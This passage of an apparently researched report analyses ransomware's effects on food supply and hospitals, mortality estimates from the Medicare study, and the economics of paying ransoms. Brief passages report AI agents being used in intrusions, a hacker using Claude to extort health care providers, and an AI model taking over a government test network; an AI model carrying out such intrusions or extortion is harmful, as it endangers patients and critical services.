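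Belgium's cyber security agency did not know whether the freezer hackers had used AI, although it blamed AI for part of the recent overall rise in incidents. Victims often cannot tell whether their attackers used AI. CISA said on 30 November that it had responded to numerous break-ins involving tools that hand much of the work to AI agents. Some were at critical infrastructure operators, which could include food companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) notes that the August advisory on AI-written scripts for industrial controllers names food and agriculture among the sectors at risk.

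AI would probably help attackers most by increasing the number of victims. Each of the three main cases involved one company, and its competitors kept operating.

### Could an attack cause hunger?

When one supplier stops, shops buy from another and people eat something else. In the spring of 2020, Covid outbreaks among workers cut American beef and pork slaughter by roughly 40% at the worst point, a much larger and longer loss than the JBS attack caused. Shops limited how much meat each customer could buy, prices rose, and farmers killed pigs they could not send to slaughter, but the country did not run out of food.

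A distributor whose customers are moving to a competitor may want to pay the ransom quickly. The public has much less reason to want a quick payment, because people can still buy food from other suppliers.

This protection weakens if many companies fail together. Suppose ten distributors of equal size supply a region. If one stops, the others must deliver 11% more, which they might manage with overtime. If five stop, the rest must double their deliveries, and they are unlikely to have enough trucks or drivers. An attacker with many AI agents might try to stop several distributors at once. Those distributors would still have food in their warehouses and could send out basic goods using paper lists and telephones. However, staff in a modern warehouse may struggle to find anything without its computers.

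The world usually stores enough grain to last more than three months, although about half of it is in China and much of the rest is far from the people who might need it. Supermarkets keep only a few days' supply of many fresh products. An attack on distribution would therefore cause shortages sooner than an attack on farms, but the damage should be easier to repair because the food would still exist.

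An attack timed to planting could reduce the harvest. According to ASIS International's *Held Hostage*, the FBI knew of six ransomware attacks on grain cooperatives during the autumn harvest of 2021 and two in early 2022 that could have disrupted supplies of seed and fertiliser. Farmers who plant late usually harvest less. If an attack delayed planting on a tenth of a country's farmland and those fields yielded 10% less, the national harvest would fall by 1%, which is within the normal variation from weather. A national shortage would require attacks on a large share of suppliers during the same few weeks, and farmers who had already received their seed would be unaffected.

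In a rich country, a cyberattack would be most likely to cause hunger by cutting off electricity or fuel for a long time. Cold stores, milking machines, flour mills and supermarket tills all need power, and so do the pumps that fuel delivery trucks. A blackout like the one GovAI examined, with 100 million people cut off for a week, would stop competing suppliers at the same time, so replacement food would have to come from outside the affected area. Most households could live for some days on the food they had at home, though failing water supplies might endanger them sooner. If the blackout lasted several weeks, hunger would become a serious danger, especially for people who could not travel or afford the remaining food.

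A smaller attack could be enough to harm a poorer country. A country that imports most of its wheat through one port, or grinds it in two or three large mills, has few alternatives when the port or a mill fails. Families who spend half their income on food may have to eat less when prices rise, even if the shops are full.

Governments can reduce the danger by planning how to move food when normal ordering fails. The US Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration have not practised their response to a cyberattack on the food sector since 2024, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that the two agencies had not fully met five of their 16 legal requirements, all in information sharing and emergency preparation. Both agencies blamed a lack of money and staff.

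## Hospitals: Change Healthcare, Ireland's health service and patient deaths

When a hospital's computers fail, ambulances can usually take patients to another hospital, but the longer journey can mean a stroke patient loses the chance of recovery. US researchers estimate that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed dozens of older Americans between 2016 and 2021.

Attacks on health care also show the limits of paying a ransom. In 2024 the owner of Change Healthcare, an American payment processor, paid $22 million and still lost control of the stolen data. In 2021 Ireland's health service refused to pay and received the decryption key free six days later, but it needed another four months to recover.

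### What stops, and what staff do instead

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain normally looks up the patient's history on a screen and orders a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The result appears on the same screen. Without the network, the doctor fills in a paper form, and staff carry the sample to the laboratory and carry or phone the result back. One hospital worker wrote on Reddit that troponin results were arriving four hours late.

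*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on that post, 183 others and 59 published studies to list 316 kinds of harm to patients. The list is more useful for showing what goes wrong in hospitals during a cyberattack. It is not a count of injured people, because it includes disruptions that clinicians on the research team judged to be risky, and most of the Reddit posts can't be checked.

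Staff lose access to the records that list allergies and current medicines. Scanners may still work, but surgeons cannot call up the images, and a spinal surgeon without them may operate at the wrong level of the spine. Radiotherapy machines cannot treat patients without their stored treatment plans, and a tumour can start growing again if a patient misses sessions. Doctors at some hospitals reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory. Pagers, telephones and electronic door locks have also failed, and some nurses gave patients whistles and bells to call for help.

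Hospitals can work on paper for weeks, though they treat fewer people and make more mistakes. Laboratory staff in one study found more wrong names and case numbers on specimens. Hospitals often send urgent cases elsewhere, and they postpone operations that can wait until the computers are working again. Some hospitals rehearse for this, including Children's National Hospital in Washington, which has a "Code Dark" drill in which staff disconnect their machines and switch to prepared procedures for each department (SecureWorld, 2024).

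An attack can also cut off a hospital's income. A hospital that cannot send bills can keep treating patients for a while, but it still has to pay its nurses and suppliers.

### Change Healthcare: paying for a promise

Change Healthcare passes information and money between American health insurers and the hospitals, doctors and pharmacies that treat their customers. Pharmacists use it to check whether a patient's insurance covers a prescription, and clinics use it to claim payment. It belongs to UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year before the attack.

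On 12 February 2024 criminals logged in to one of Change Healthcare's remote access portals with a stolen password. The portal did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the US Senate that the criminals moved through the network, copied data and released ransomware nine days after logging in. UnitedHealth then cut Change's connections to stop the ransomware from reaching anyone else.

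The hospitals' own computers still worked, but claims and payments stopped across the country. Some patients had to pay the full price of their medicines or go without, and small practices had trouble paying their staff. The American Hospital Association (2024) called it the most consequential cyberattack in the history of US health care. In the association's survey that March, 74% of hospitals reported some effect on patient care, often because they could not get an insurer's approval for treatment.

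UnitedHealth kept many of them going with more than $6 billion in interest-free loans, according to HealthLeaders. These loans are a large part of why an attack on a national payment system did not close hospitals. Loans can cover lost income for a month or two, but they can't replace blood tests when an attack makes those unavailable.

CBS News reported that Witty decided to pay the ransom, $22 million in bitcoin, to a Russia-based gang called BlackCat or ALPHV. Like many ransomware gangs, BlackCat supplied the software and shared the proceeds with affiliates who did the break-ins. After UnitedHealth paid, the gang's leaders apparently kept all the money, posted a fake police notice and disappeared. The affiliate who had broken into Change Healthcare complained publicly of being cheated and claimed to still have the data. In April another gang, RansomHub, demanded a second payment and published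 samples of the files.

The breach turned out to involve the data of nearly 193 million people, more than half the population of the United States. This Week Health's *HBO Medical Drama "The Pitt" Depicts ED Shutdown Resulting From Ransomware Attack* also gives the figure of nearly 193 million.

A victim can ask the criminals to decrypt a few files as proof before paying for a key. The victim has no similar way to check a promise to delete stolen data, because the criminals can always keep another copy, and in this case they did not trust each other. The scenario's fourth condition, a credible offer to restore what has stopped, is therefore easier to meet for locked systems than for stolen data.

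The attack on Change Healthcare cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024, well over 100 times the ransom. Lloyd's had assumed a similar ratio in its scenario of a global ransomware attack. When the ransom is so small compared with the damage, a company may reasonably pay even if it thinks the decryption key will speed up recovery by only a few days.

### Ireland gets the key for nothing

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public hospitals and community health services. In March 2021 an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. Over the next eight weeks, members of the Conti gang moved through the HSE's connected networks, and on 14 May they released ransomware. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain it. The attack disabled all clinical and non-clinical systems, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*.

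Emergency departments stayed open, but hospitals cancelled many outpatient appointments and scans. Straw and colleagues cite a report on five Irish cancer patients whose radiotherapy the attack interrupted. Going to another public hospital would not have helped most patients, because the others had lost the use of their computers too.

The gang reportedly demanded about $20 million, and the government refused to pay. On 20 May the gang handed over a decryption key without payment, but still threatened to sell or publish the patients' data. Its reasons are unclear, though it may have feared that a government would hunt it harder than a company would. In Düsseldorf in 2020, attackers who seem to have meant to extort a university also gave up their key after police told them they had hit its hospital.

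A decryption key only makes files readable again. Before reconnecting a server, the HSE's staff had to test the criminals' decryption tool, run it, remove the malware and check that the attackers had left no way back in. They had to do this for thousands of servers, starting with those that other systems depended on. Then clinicians and clerks had to enter weeks of paper notes. The HSE had decrypted all its servers and restored 99% of its applications by 21 September, more than four months after the attack.

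The key helped because the HSE had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, as the consulting firm PwC found when it reviewed the attack for the service. Without the key, the HSE would probably have lost some data for good and taken considerably longer to recover. Ireland's refusal to pay therefore worked out better than the government could have expected, and another country that refuses cannot count on getting a free key.

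Restoration can be much faster on a small network. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported on a clinic whose attackers demanded $1.5 million. Its negotiator got them down to $435,000 over a weekend, and the clinic was running again by the end of Monday. An attacker can plausibly promise a clinic that it will recover within days, but the same promise to a national health service is much less convincing, even if the attacker really does have a working decryption key to hand over.

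### Synnovis and the missing blood tests

On 3 June 2024 the Qilin gang attacked Synnovis, a company that does blood tests for two large London hospital groups, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', and for family doctors across the south-east of the city. Staff had to handle requests and results by hand, so the laboratories could analyse only a fraction of the normal number of samples.

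Surgeons need matching blood on hand in case a patient bleeds heavily. The laboratories could not match blood types at the usual speed, so the hospitals used more type O, which is safe for most patients. Stocks ran low, and the health service appealed nationally for donors. Over the following months, the two hospital groups postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations. Synnovis did not pay, and Qilin published the stolen data within weeks.

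Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. Most of the incidents apparently caused little lasting damage. King's College Hospital confirmed the death in June 2025, after its investigators found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. The attack therefore contributed to the death, but the patient might have died without it.

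Qilin disrupted several hospitals and many doctors' surgeries on the same day by disabling Synnovis, a supplier with no patients of its own, without breaking into each of them. The Change Healthcare attack did the same on a national scale. For an attacker who wants to reach many hospitals, disabling a shared supplier takes less effort than using a worm or carrying out a thousand separate break-ins.

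### Deaths that are hard to prove

Investigators can rarely say that a particular patient would have lived if the hospital had not been attacked. In Düsseldorf, an ambulance took a seriously ill woman to a more distant city because the university hospital could not admit her, and she died. Many newspapers called hers the first death from ransomware. German prosecutors investigated for two months and concluded that the delay had probably made no difference because she was so ill.

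The American case of Nicko Silar is stronger. Nicko was born in July 2019 at an Alabama hospital where ransomware had disabled the computers, including the large screen at the nurses' station that showed babies' heartbeats. Staff missed signs that the umbilical cord was around the baby's neck, and Nicko died nine months later of brain damage. SecureWorld quotes a text message from the doctor, who had not seen the heart readings: "This was preventable." The hospital denied responsibility and the family settled the lawsuit, so no court decided whether the hospital was responsible.

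Such evidence is scarce partly because an attack can damage the systems that record patients' care, as Jeff Tully, a doctor who studies hospital attacks, told Michigan Public (2023).

### The Medicare study

Researchers can avoid this problem by using insurance claims, because hospitals file them even for patients whose care was recorded on paper. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay used claims from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. They linked the claims to their own database of 74 ransomware attacks, which hit 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

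In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the department. Hospitals received 26% fewer patients by ambulance. Numbers were back to normal within two to three weeks.

The researchers compared patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and left before it started. The attack could not have influenced which patients were already there. Comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading, because a hospital under attack sends away some of its sickest patients.

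That creates another problem. People still in hospital on any given day are sicker on average than those who have gone home. To remove this difference, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that nobody had attacked, in the same state but a different hospital region. The effect of the attack is the gap at attacked hospitals minus the gap at the others:

Effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

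Here *A* is the death rate at attacked hospitals and *C* the rate at comparison hospitals. The subscript 1 marks patients who were in hospital when the attack began, and 0 marks those who had already left. In the appendix to the published study by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, the unadjusted gap between these two groups of patients was 2.8 percentage points at comparison hospitals and 4.0 at attacked ones. The attack therefore added about 1.2 points, or 1.27 after adjustments for age and illness. The researchers then repeated the calculation using hospitals that criminals attacked later as a second comparison group.

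The results rose between the early version and the one that appeared in an economics journal in 2026.

| | Early version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in death rate, against hospitals in the same state | 0.77 points (21%) | 1.27 points (34%) |
| Rise in death rate, against hospitals attacked later | 1.2 points (36%) | 1.40 points (38%) |
| Estimated deaths of Medicare patients, 2016–2021 | 42 to 67 | 69 to 76 |

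Most news coverage still repeats the figure of 42 to 67 deaths. *The State of Ransomware in the U.S* (Dissent, 2024) reproduced it from a report by the security company Emsisoft. Straw and colleagues give the newer figure, which comes to about one death a month. Dividing the deaths by the rise in the death rate gives roughly 5,400 to 5,600 exposed patients for either figure. The estimate therefore seems to have grown because the researchers found a larger rise in the death rate, perhaps by choosing more similar comparison hospitals, and not because they counted more exposed patients.

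### How firm is the number?

The range of 69 to 76 deaths reflects only the choice between two comparison groups, so it understates the uncertainty. Given the statistical uncertainty in the first result, the rise could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, or roughly 20 to 120 deaths. The early version's smaller result had a 7% probability of arising by chance if attacks had no effect, so it missed the usual 5% standard, which the published results easily meet.

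When Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, the effect shrank only slightly, to 1.15 points relative to hospitals in the same state. But with fewer patients in the analysis, the result was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

The early version raises a more serious doubt. It found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, a measure that includes deaths in hospital. Some patients who would have gone home or to a hospice to die may have stayed in hospital because the attack delayed their discharge. In that case, the attack mainly changed where they died. Alternatively, a real effect may be hard to detect among the many other deaths in those 30 days. The finding does not disprove the main result, but it is a reason to treat the number of deaths as uncertain.

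Other evidence in the early version suggests that the effect is real. In the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, the death rate rose by 36–55%, more than in the whole group, as one would expect if the disruption itself was killing people. The rise among Black patients was larger still, at 62–73%.

The estimate also leaves out most of the people an attack might kill, including patients with private insurance (such as private Medicare plans), patients who arrived after the attack began, and anyone who died in an ambulance on the way to another hospital. The true total for those six years is probably higher than 76, though nobody knows by how much.

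### The hospitals next door

In May 2021 ransomware hit four San Diego hospitals that belonged to one group and accounted for about a quarter of the county's hospital patients. They were without their electronic records for a month. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff and colleagues studied two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. More patients and ambulances arrived there, people waited longer, and more of them gave up and left. The American Hospital Association (2023) called this the "ransomware blast radius".

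*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examined cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals. In the month before the attack, four of the ten people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital survived without serious brain damage. One of 22 did during the attack, and five of 12 did in the month after.

This frightening result has become a popular statistic. An article on UC San Diego's website described it as a fall of nearly 90% in the odds of such a recovery. But the result depends on only a few patients. If three more of the 22 had recovered well, the rate would have been 18%. The researchers also lacked full data on how long the ambulances took and whether bystanders had started resuscitation, so they could not show that the attack caused the deaths.

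The Medicare researchers found no significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. This finding and the one on cardiac arrest may both be right, because the Medicare researchers studied patients who had already been admitted, whereas someone in cardiac arrest needs a free team immediately. The Medicare data are also too limited to rule out an increase in deaths at the single nearest hospital almost as large as the one at attacked hospitals.

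Straw and colleagues cite earlier work by Neprash's team, which found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for rural victims than for urban ones. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the team began a study of rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

### Hospital attacks in 2026

Attacks have become more common since the period the Medicare study covered. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* counted 43 attacks on American health care organisations of all kinds in 2016 and 91 in 2021. The FBI received 238 ransomware reports from the sector in 2024, although it collects its data differently from the paper. Emsisoft counted 141 affected hospitals in 2023, nearly as many as the Medicare study found in six years. If the 2023 attacks were as deadly as the earlier ones, they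 killed about 60 Medicare patients.

No full count for 2026 exists yet, but cases came steadily in the autumn. On 26 October an attack hit the University of New Mexico's health system, which has the state's only top-level trauma centre. Employees got a phone alert telling them to switch off and unplug every desktop computer. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reported that the hospital sent ambulances elsewhere for about two hours, cancelled the day's outpatient operations, and began restoring its systems that afternoon. *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (EMS1, 2026) reported that somebody also claimed to have stolen patient and employee data.

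Small hospitals had a harder time. A hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, sent critical patients away and worked on paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). In November, a cyber incident delayed prescriptions at a Californian hospital, and a hospital in New Hampshire diverted ambulances during an outage that Topping (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*, described only as a suspected attack. In early reports, it is often unclear whether the cause was ransomware, another intrusion or an ordinary failure, so any running total is doubtful.

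AI has certainly played a part in extorting health care providers, since the hacker who used Claude in 2025 stole data from some of them. Greig doesn't mention AI in describing the New Mexico attack, and hospitals rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge whether attackers used it.

The older cases suggest that AI could leave defenders less time to catch an intruder. The criminals spent nine days inside Change Healthcare and eight weeks inside the HSE before they locked anything, and the defenders could have caught them at any point. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over the UK government's hardest test network. However, AI would not shorten the time it takes to copy stolen data over a given connection. BlackCat claimed to have taken six terabytes from Change, which would take five and a half days to copy at a steady 100 megabits a second.

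### If many hospitals failed at once

The WannaCry attack is the closest thing to a test of how disrupting many hospitals at once affects patients. In May 2017 it disrupted dozens of English hospitals on the same day and led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments. Some emergency departments had to turn patients away. A 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues found about 6% fewer admissions at the infected hospitals that week and no rise in deaths.

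A later study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, did find that hospitals affected by WannaCry had higher death rates over the whole of 2017. If 100 on the study's index means the expected number of deaths, as is usual, the affected hospitals had about 7% more deaths than otherwise similar ones. An attack that lasted a few days is very unlikely to have raised the whole year's deaths that much. Poorly run hospitals may have had both more deaths and more unpatched computers. The evidence from WannaCry is therefore reassuring, but only mildly, because Hutchins's kill switch stopped it spreading within hours and most English hospitals kept working.

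The danger grows with the share of hospitals that fail. If attackers disable a share *s* of a region's hospital capacity, and each affected hospital turns away a share *d* of its patients, the number of patients at the working hospitals rises by a fraction *s* × *d* / (1 − *s*).

| Share of hospitals attacked | Extra patients elsewhere if victims turn away 20% | If they turn away 50% |
|---|---|---|
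| 25% | 7% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% | 150% |
| 90% | 180% | 450% |

The San Diego attack belongs in the first row. The two neighbouring emergency departments saw 15% more patients than in the month before, according to Pham and colleagues. They struggled to absorb even this increase, and the number of patients waiting there for a bed elsewhere in the hospital rose by 72%, from about 15 to 25 on an average day. A region that lost half its hospitals would have to make room for considerably more patients, and one that lost three quarters could not make room for them all.

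Ambulance diversion would stop working long before that point. If every hospital in a city asks ambulances to go elsewhere, crews have to ignore the request and take patients to the nearest one. Hospitals working from paper records would then treat the stroke and heart attack patients they now send away, and death rates would be higher than those in the Medicare study.

The study's results imply a little under one Medicare death for every two hospitals attacked. If attackers hit 1,000 American hospitals on one day, about a quarter of the total by the study's count, simple multiplication gives a starting estimate of around 450 deaths. That covers only patients with traditional Medicare who were already in hospital, and it assumes that neighbouring hospitals can still help. The true number would probably be in the thousands, though no study has measured the effects of an attack on that scale.

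So many deaths would put a government under more pressure to pay than any attack on meat or groceries could, and would make a law against paying ransoms very hard to enforce. But the HSE took four months to recover even with the decryption key, and a thousand hospitals would be competing for the few specialists who can help. Even if a ransom were paid, most patients in the first and most dangerous weeks would be treated in hospitals relying on paper records.

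## Would society pay? Colonial Pipeline, Costa Rica and the payment bans

In May 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid criminals about $4.4 million, a day after they locked its computers. The payment helped little, because the company restored its systems mostly from its own backups. A year later Costa Rica refused to pay a gang that had disabled its tax and customs systems. The government declared a national emergency, and the country went without those systems for about two months.

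Most victims now refuse to pay. Coveware, an American firm that negotiates with extortionists for their victims, reports that only 19% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 ended in payment, the lowest share in its records (Coveware by Veeam, *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, 2026). But few of those victims were deciding for a whole country or with many lives at stake.

### Colonial pays before checking its backups

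Colonial's pipelines run from Texas to New Jersey and carry nearly half the East Coast's fuel. On 29 April 2021, hackers from a gang called DarkSide entered the company's network with a compromised password, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Turbocharged Cyberattacks Are Coming Under Empowered AI Agents*. The password belonged to an old remote-access account that Colonial thought it had closed, and the account didn't require multi-factor authentication. The hackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, and on 7 May they encrypted the company's office computers. Colonial shut down its pipelines to keep the ransomware from reaching the systems that run them.

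The company was negotiating by that afternoon and paid 75 bitcoins the next day. It expected to need several days to find out whether its backups were usable. Government Technology reported that rebuilding the system could have kept the pipeline shut for a week if the backups had been corrupted and Colonial had refused to pay. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate hearing a month after the attack that paying was "the hardest decision I have made in my 39 years in the energy ..." (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

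The decryption tool worked, although early reports said it had failed. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, which ran the recovery, told a House committee that the tool had some bugs and that Mandiant used the backups because they were quicker, according to SC Media's *I did not like handing that money over to criminals*. The pipeline stayed shut for six days. Drivers panic-bought fuel, and many filling stations in the south-east ran out, KTVZ reported. Colonial's payment was in effect insurance against bad backups. JBS made a similar payment a few weeks later, when most of its plants were already running.

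The FBI traced the ransom through bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which it held the private key, which works roughly like a password. The Department of Justice did not explain how the FBI got the key. It seized 63.7 bitcoins, or 85% of the coins paid, but they were worth only $2.3 million because bitcoin's price had fallen. Blount had given the FBI the payment address within two days of the attack, which may have helped, but other victims cannot count on a similar recovery.

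### Costa Rica refuses

In April 2022 the Conti gang, which had attacked Ireland's health service the year before, broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and then into other public bodies. It demanded $10 million. President Carlos Alvarado, who had three weeks left in office, refused to pay.

The ministry switched off its tax and customs platforms. Importers and exporters had to submit their paperwork by email or by hand, and containers piled up at the ports. Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day, apparently the first any country had declared over a cyberattack. The government soon counted 27 affected institutions. Conti raised its demand to $20 million, urged citizens to pressure the government and published most of the data it had stolen.

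On 31 May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals and clinics. Staff took the digital medical records offline and went back to paper, and tens of thousands of patients had to wait for new appointments. The main tax and customs systems were working again in June.

One Costa Rican business group estimated trade losses of up to $125 million in the first two days. The group had reason to estimate high, and much of that trade was probably delayed rather than lost. But even a tenth of that sum would have exceeded the original ransom, and the disruption went on for weeks.

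Refusing to pay may still have been right. A decryption key would have saved the ministry only part of the work, since Ireland's health service got one free and still needed four months to recover. Dealing with Conti was also risky, because the gang might not have been around to help if the key failed on some server. Researchers at the security firm AdvIntel concluded that its leaders were already shutting it down and wanted publicity from the attack more than money.

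### When paying makes sense

A victim that thinks only of its own losses should pay if the ransom *R* is smaller than the loss it can expect to avoid:

*R* < *q* × *L*

Here *L* is the loss that early recovery would prevent, and *q* is the chance that paying brings early recovery. If *L* is $50 million and *q* is 0.6, the victim should pay up to $30 million. If the attacker has no key, as with JadePuffer's first victim, *q* is zero and the victim should pay nothing.

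*q* is easy to overestimate, because a working key doesn't bring earlier recovery if the backups are faster. Colonial had to guess on the first day whether a key would help. Suppose it saw a 30% chance that its backups were useless, and a 90% chance that the criminals' tool would work in that case. Then *q* was 0.27, and a $4.4 million ransom was worth paying if early recovery would save more than about $16 million. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a payment can be reasonable when it is made and still turn out to be useless. Blount told Congress that the company had not tracked what the attack cost it, so the real *L* is unknown.

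The rule leaves out the harm *F* from future attacks that the payment funds or encourages. Society as a whole gains from a payment only if

*R* + *F* < *q* × *L*

Paying a $10 million ransom leaves the same victim $20 million better off on average. If the payment leads to attacks that cost other people $25 million, society is $5 million worse off, but the victim still gains by paying. An *F* of $25 million is quite plausible. Lloyd's scenario of a global ransomware attack had about $100 of damage for each dollar of ransom. At that ratio, new attacks that earned the criminals only $250,000 would cause $25 million of damage.

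A private victim also ignores some of the benefits of paying. Colonial's shutdown hurt drivers, airports and fuel dealers as well as Colonial, so society's *L* was larger than the company's. Critical infrastructure is the hardest case for policy because paying there may attract the most dangerous attacks but may also spare the most people outside the company. Much of the argument about bans is about which effect is larger.

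The 2023 attacks on the casino companies Caesars and MGM are a poor measure of what paying a ransom saves, because the two companies started with different damage. Hackers hit both within days of each other. Caesars reportedly paid $15 million, and said the attack had not disrupted its casinos or hotels. MGM refused to pay, had to shut down many of its systems, and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of downtime. Coveware by Veeam says that victims still bring up this $85 million gap years later as proof that paying is cheaper.

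### How many victims pay

Three organisations publish estimates of how many victims pay, and each counts different people.

Among Coveware's clients, the share that paid a ransom fell from a yearly average of 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the share of victims who paid in 2025 at 28%, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 managers at organisations that ransomware had hit. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of the organisations whose data had been encrypted paid.

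| Estimate | Victims it covers | Share that paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, April to June 2026 | Its own cases | 19% | $150,000 |
| Coveware, April to June 2026 | Its own cases with theft of data only | 15% | – |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Known attacks worldwide | 28% | $59,565 |
| Sophos, early 2026 | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data | 48% | – |

Sophos's figure is higher partly because it leaves out victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted, who seldom pay. Coveware's clients also have an experienced adviser who usually advises against paying. Coveware warns that its cases are not a representative sample.

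All three companies also have something to sell. Coveware charges for advice, and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software, which a company needs if it wants to refuse to pay. Chainalysis sells its tracing tools to police forces and banks. These interests are a reason not to rely on a single quarter's numbers, but they don't make the numbers false, and firms with different interests all report a fall.

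The latest drop in Chainalysis's payment rate probably overstates how much less willing victims became to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the rate as about 79% in 2022, 72% in 2023 and 64% in 2024, before the drop to below 29%. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, but they exaggerate, so some of the new "victims" may never have had anything to pay for. If Chainalysis divides by the number of claimed attacks, that increase alone would have cut the rate from 64% to about 43% with no change in the number of payers. The number of payers would then have fallen by about a third, which is still a large drop.

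Total ransom payments have fallen much less than the number of victims who pay, because those who do pay are paying more. Chainalysis had traced $820 million in payments for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024, and expected the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it identified more payments.

A few very large payments now drive up the average. Coveware's average for the second quarter of 2026 was $1.88 million, more than twelve times the median. The company's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes much of this to Silent Ransom, a group that steals confidential files from well-known law firms. Its members pose as IT support in phone calls to employees, and some have walked into law offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer.

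So some of the best-paid extortionists of 2026 did not shut down any of their victims' operations. Encryption or other disruption appeared in 42% of Coveware's cases that quarter, down from 58% in the previous quarter. Criminals who only want money seem to be moving away from the disruptive attacks that the scenario depends on.

### Why fewer victims pay

Companies have got better at restoring their systems, which lowers *L*. Regulators and insurers now ask more questions about payments. Police have broken up several large gangs, and some of the small ones that replaced them use ransomware so badly written that experts can unlock the files without the criminals' help.

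Victims have also learned that gangs may keep stolen data after being paid to delete it. In February 2024, police in Britain, the United States and other countries took over the servers of LockBit, then the biggest ransomware gang, and found data that victims had paid to have deleted. Until then, many advisers had told clients that LockBit would keep its word because its income depended on its reputation. Nobody outside the gang could check whether it had deleted the data, so its undeserved reputation survived.

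In June 2026, a new group called Icarus stole data belonging to customers of Klue, a company that handles sales information for other businesses. Icarus said it was deleting the files, reportedly after a payment, but a second group then produced samples of the data and demanded money again. Icarus had apparently been hacked itself, so it could not have kept the data safe even if it had meant to keep its promise. Change Healthcare's owner had a similar experience in 2024 after paying $22 million.

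Decryption keys have a better record. The law firm BakerHostetler calculated that 98% of its clients who paid in 2020 received a working decryption tool, according to SC Media. Nearly all of these clients used professional negotiators, and they often dealt with established gangs, so the figure is probably too high for a small firm facing an unknown attacker. A working tool also may not recover all the data. In a Sophos survey published in 2021, organisations that paid got back 65% of their encrypted data on average, and only 8% got everything.

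That survey and BakerHostetler's figure are old, and no equally direct figure for 2026 is available. The trend may be downward. One-person and very small operations made up 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13% in the first, and advisers have little history to judge whether these attackers can deliver a decryption key.

Victims still pay low demands more often. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the gang Akira attacked large numbers of mid-sized companies, asked for relatively little and was paid more often than average. A company with weak backups may pay $100,000, even if it objects to paying criminals, because another week of closure would cost more.

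### What kidnappers do better

People have paid ransoms for hostages for much longer than for data, and that trade is surprisingly orderly. Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, studied it in *Kidnap* (2019). A small group of insurers at Lloyd's of London covers most of the companies and wealthy people who buy protection. After a kidnapping, an experienced adviser helps the family or employer bargain. The adviser starts with a low offer, takes time and raises it by smaller and smaller amounts, so that the kidnappers conclude the money is running out.

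The insurers gain from this restraint because one overly large ransom raises the ransom in every later kidnapping. They share advisers and information, and in effect they manage part of *F* for their customers. The kidnappers also have reason to cooperate, since nobody pays a gang known for killing its hostages. Nearly all hostages in insured cases come home.

Ransomware lacks most of these conditions. An adviser in a kidnapping can spend weeks bargaining, but a factory or hospital loses money or endangers patients every day its systems are down. Shortland and the insurance scholar Tom Baker point out that a cyber insurer often covers lost business too, so paying a ransom quickly can cost it less than covering a longer shutdown. This pushed insurers towards paying in the years when ransoms were rising fastest. The market was also new and competitive, so it was hard for any insurer to hold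 out against ransom demands for the common good.

Once a gang releases a hostage, it has nothing left to sell, whereas a data thief can keep a copy after being paid. A decryption key is more like a hostage than like copied data, and unlocking a few files is like the proof of life that a family asks for. Kidnappers also usually live among local strongmen who profit from order and may punish a gang that breaks its deals. A hacker in another country using a new alias has nobody like that to answer to.

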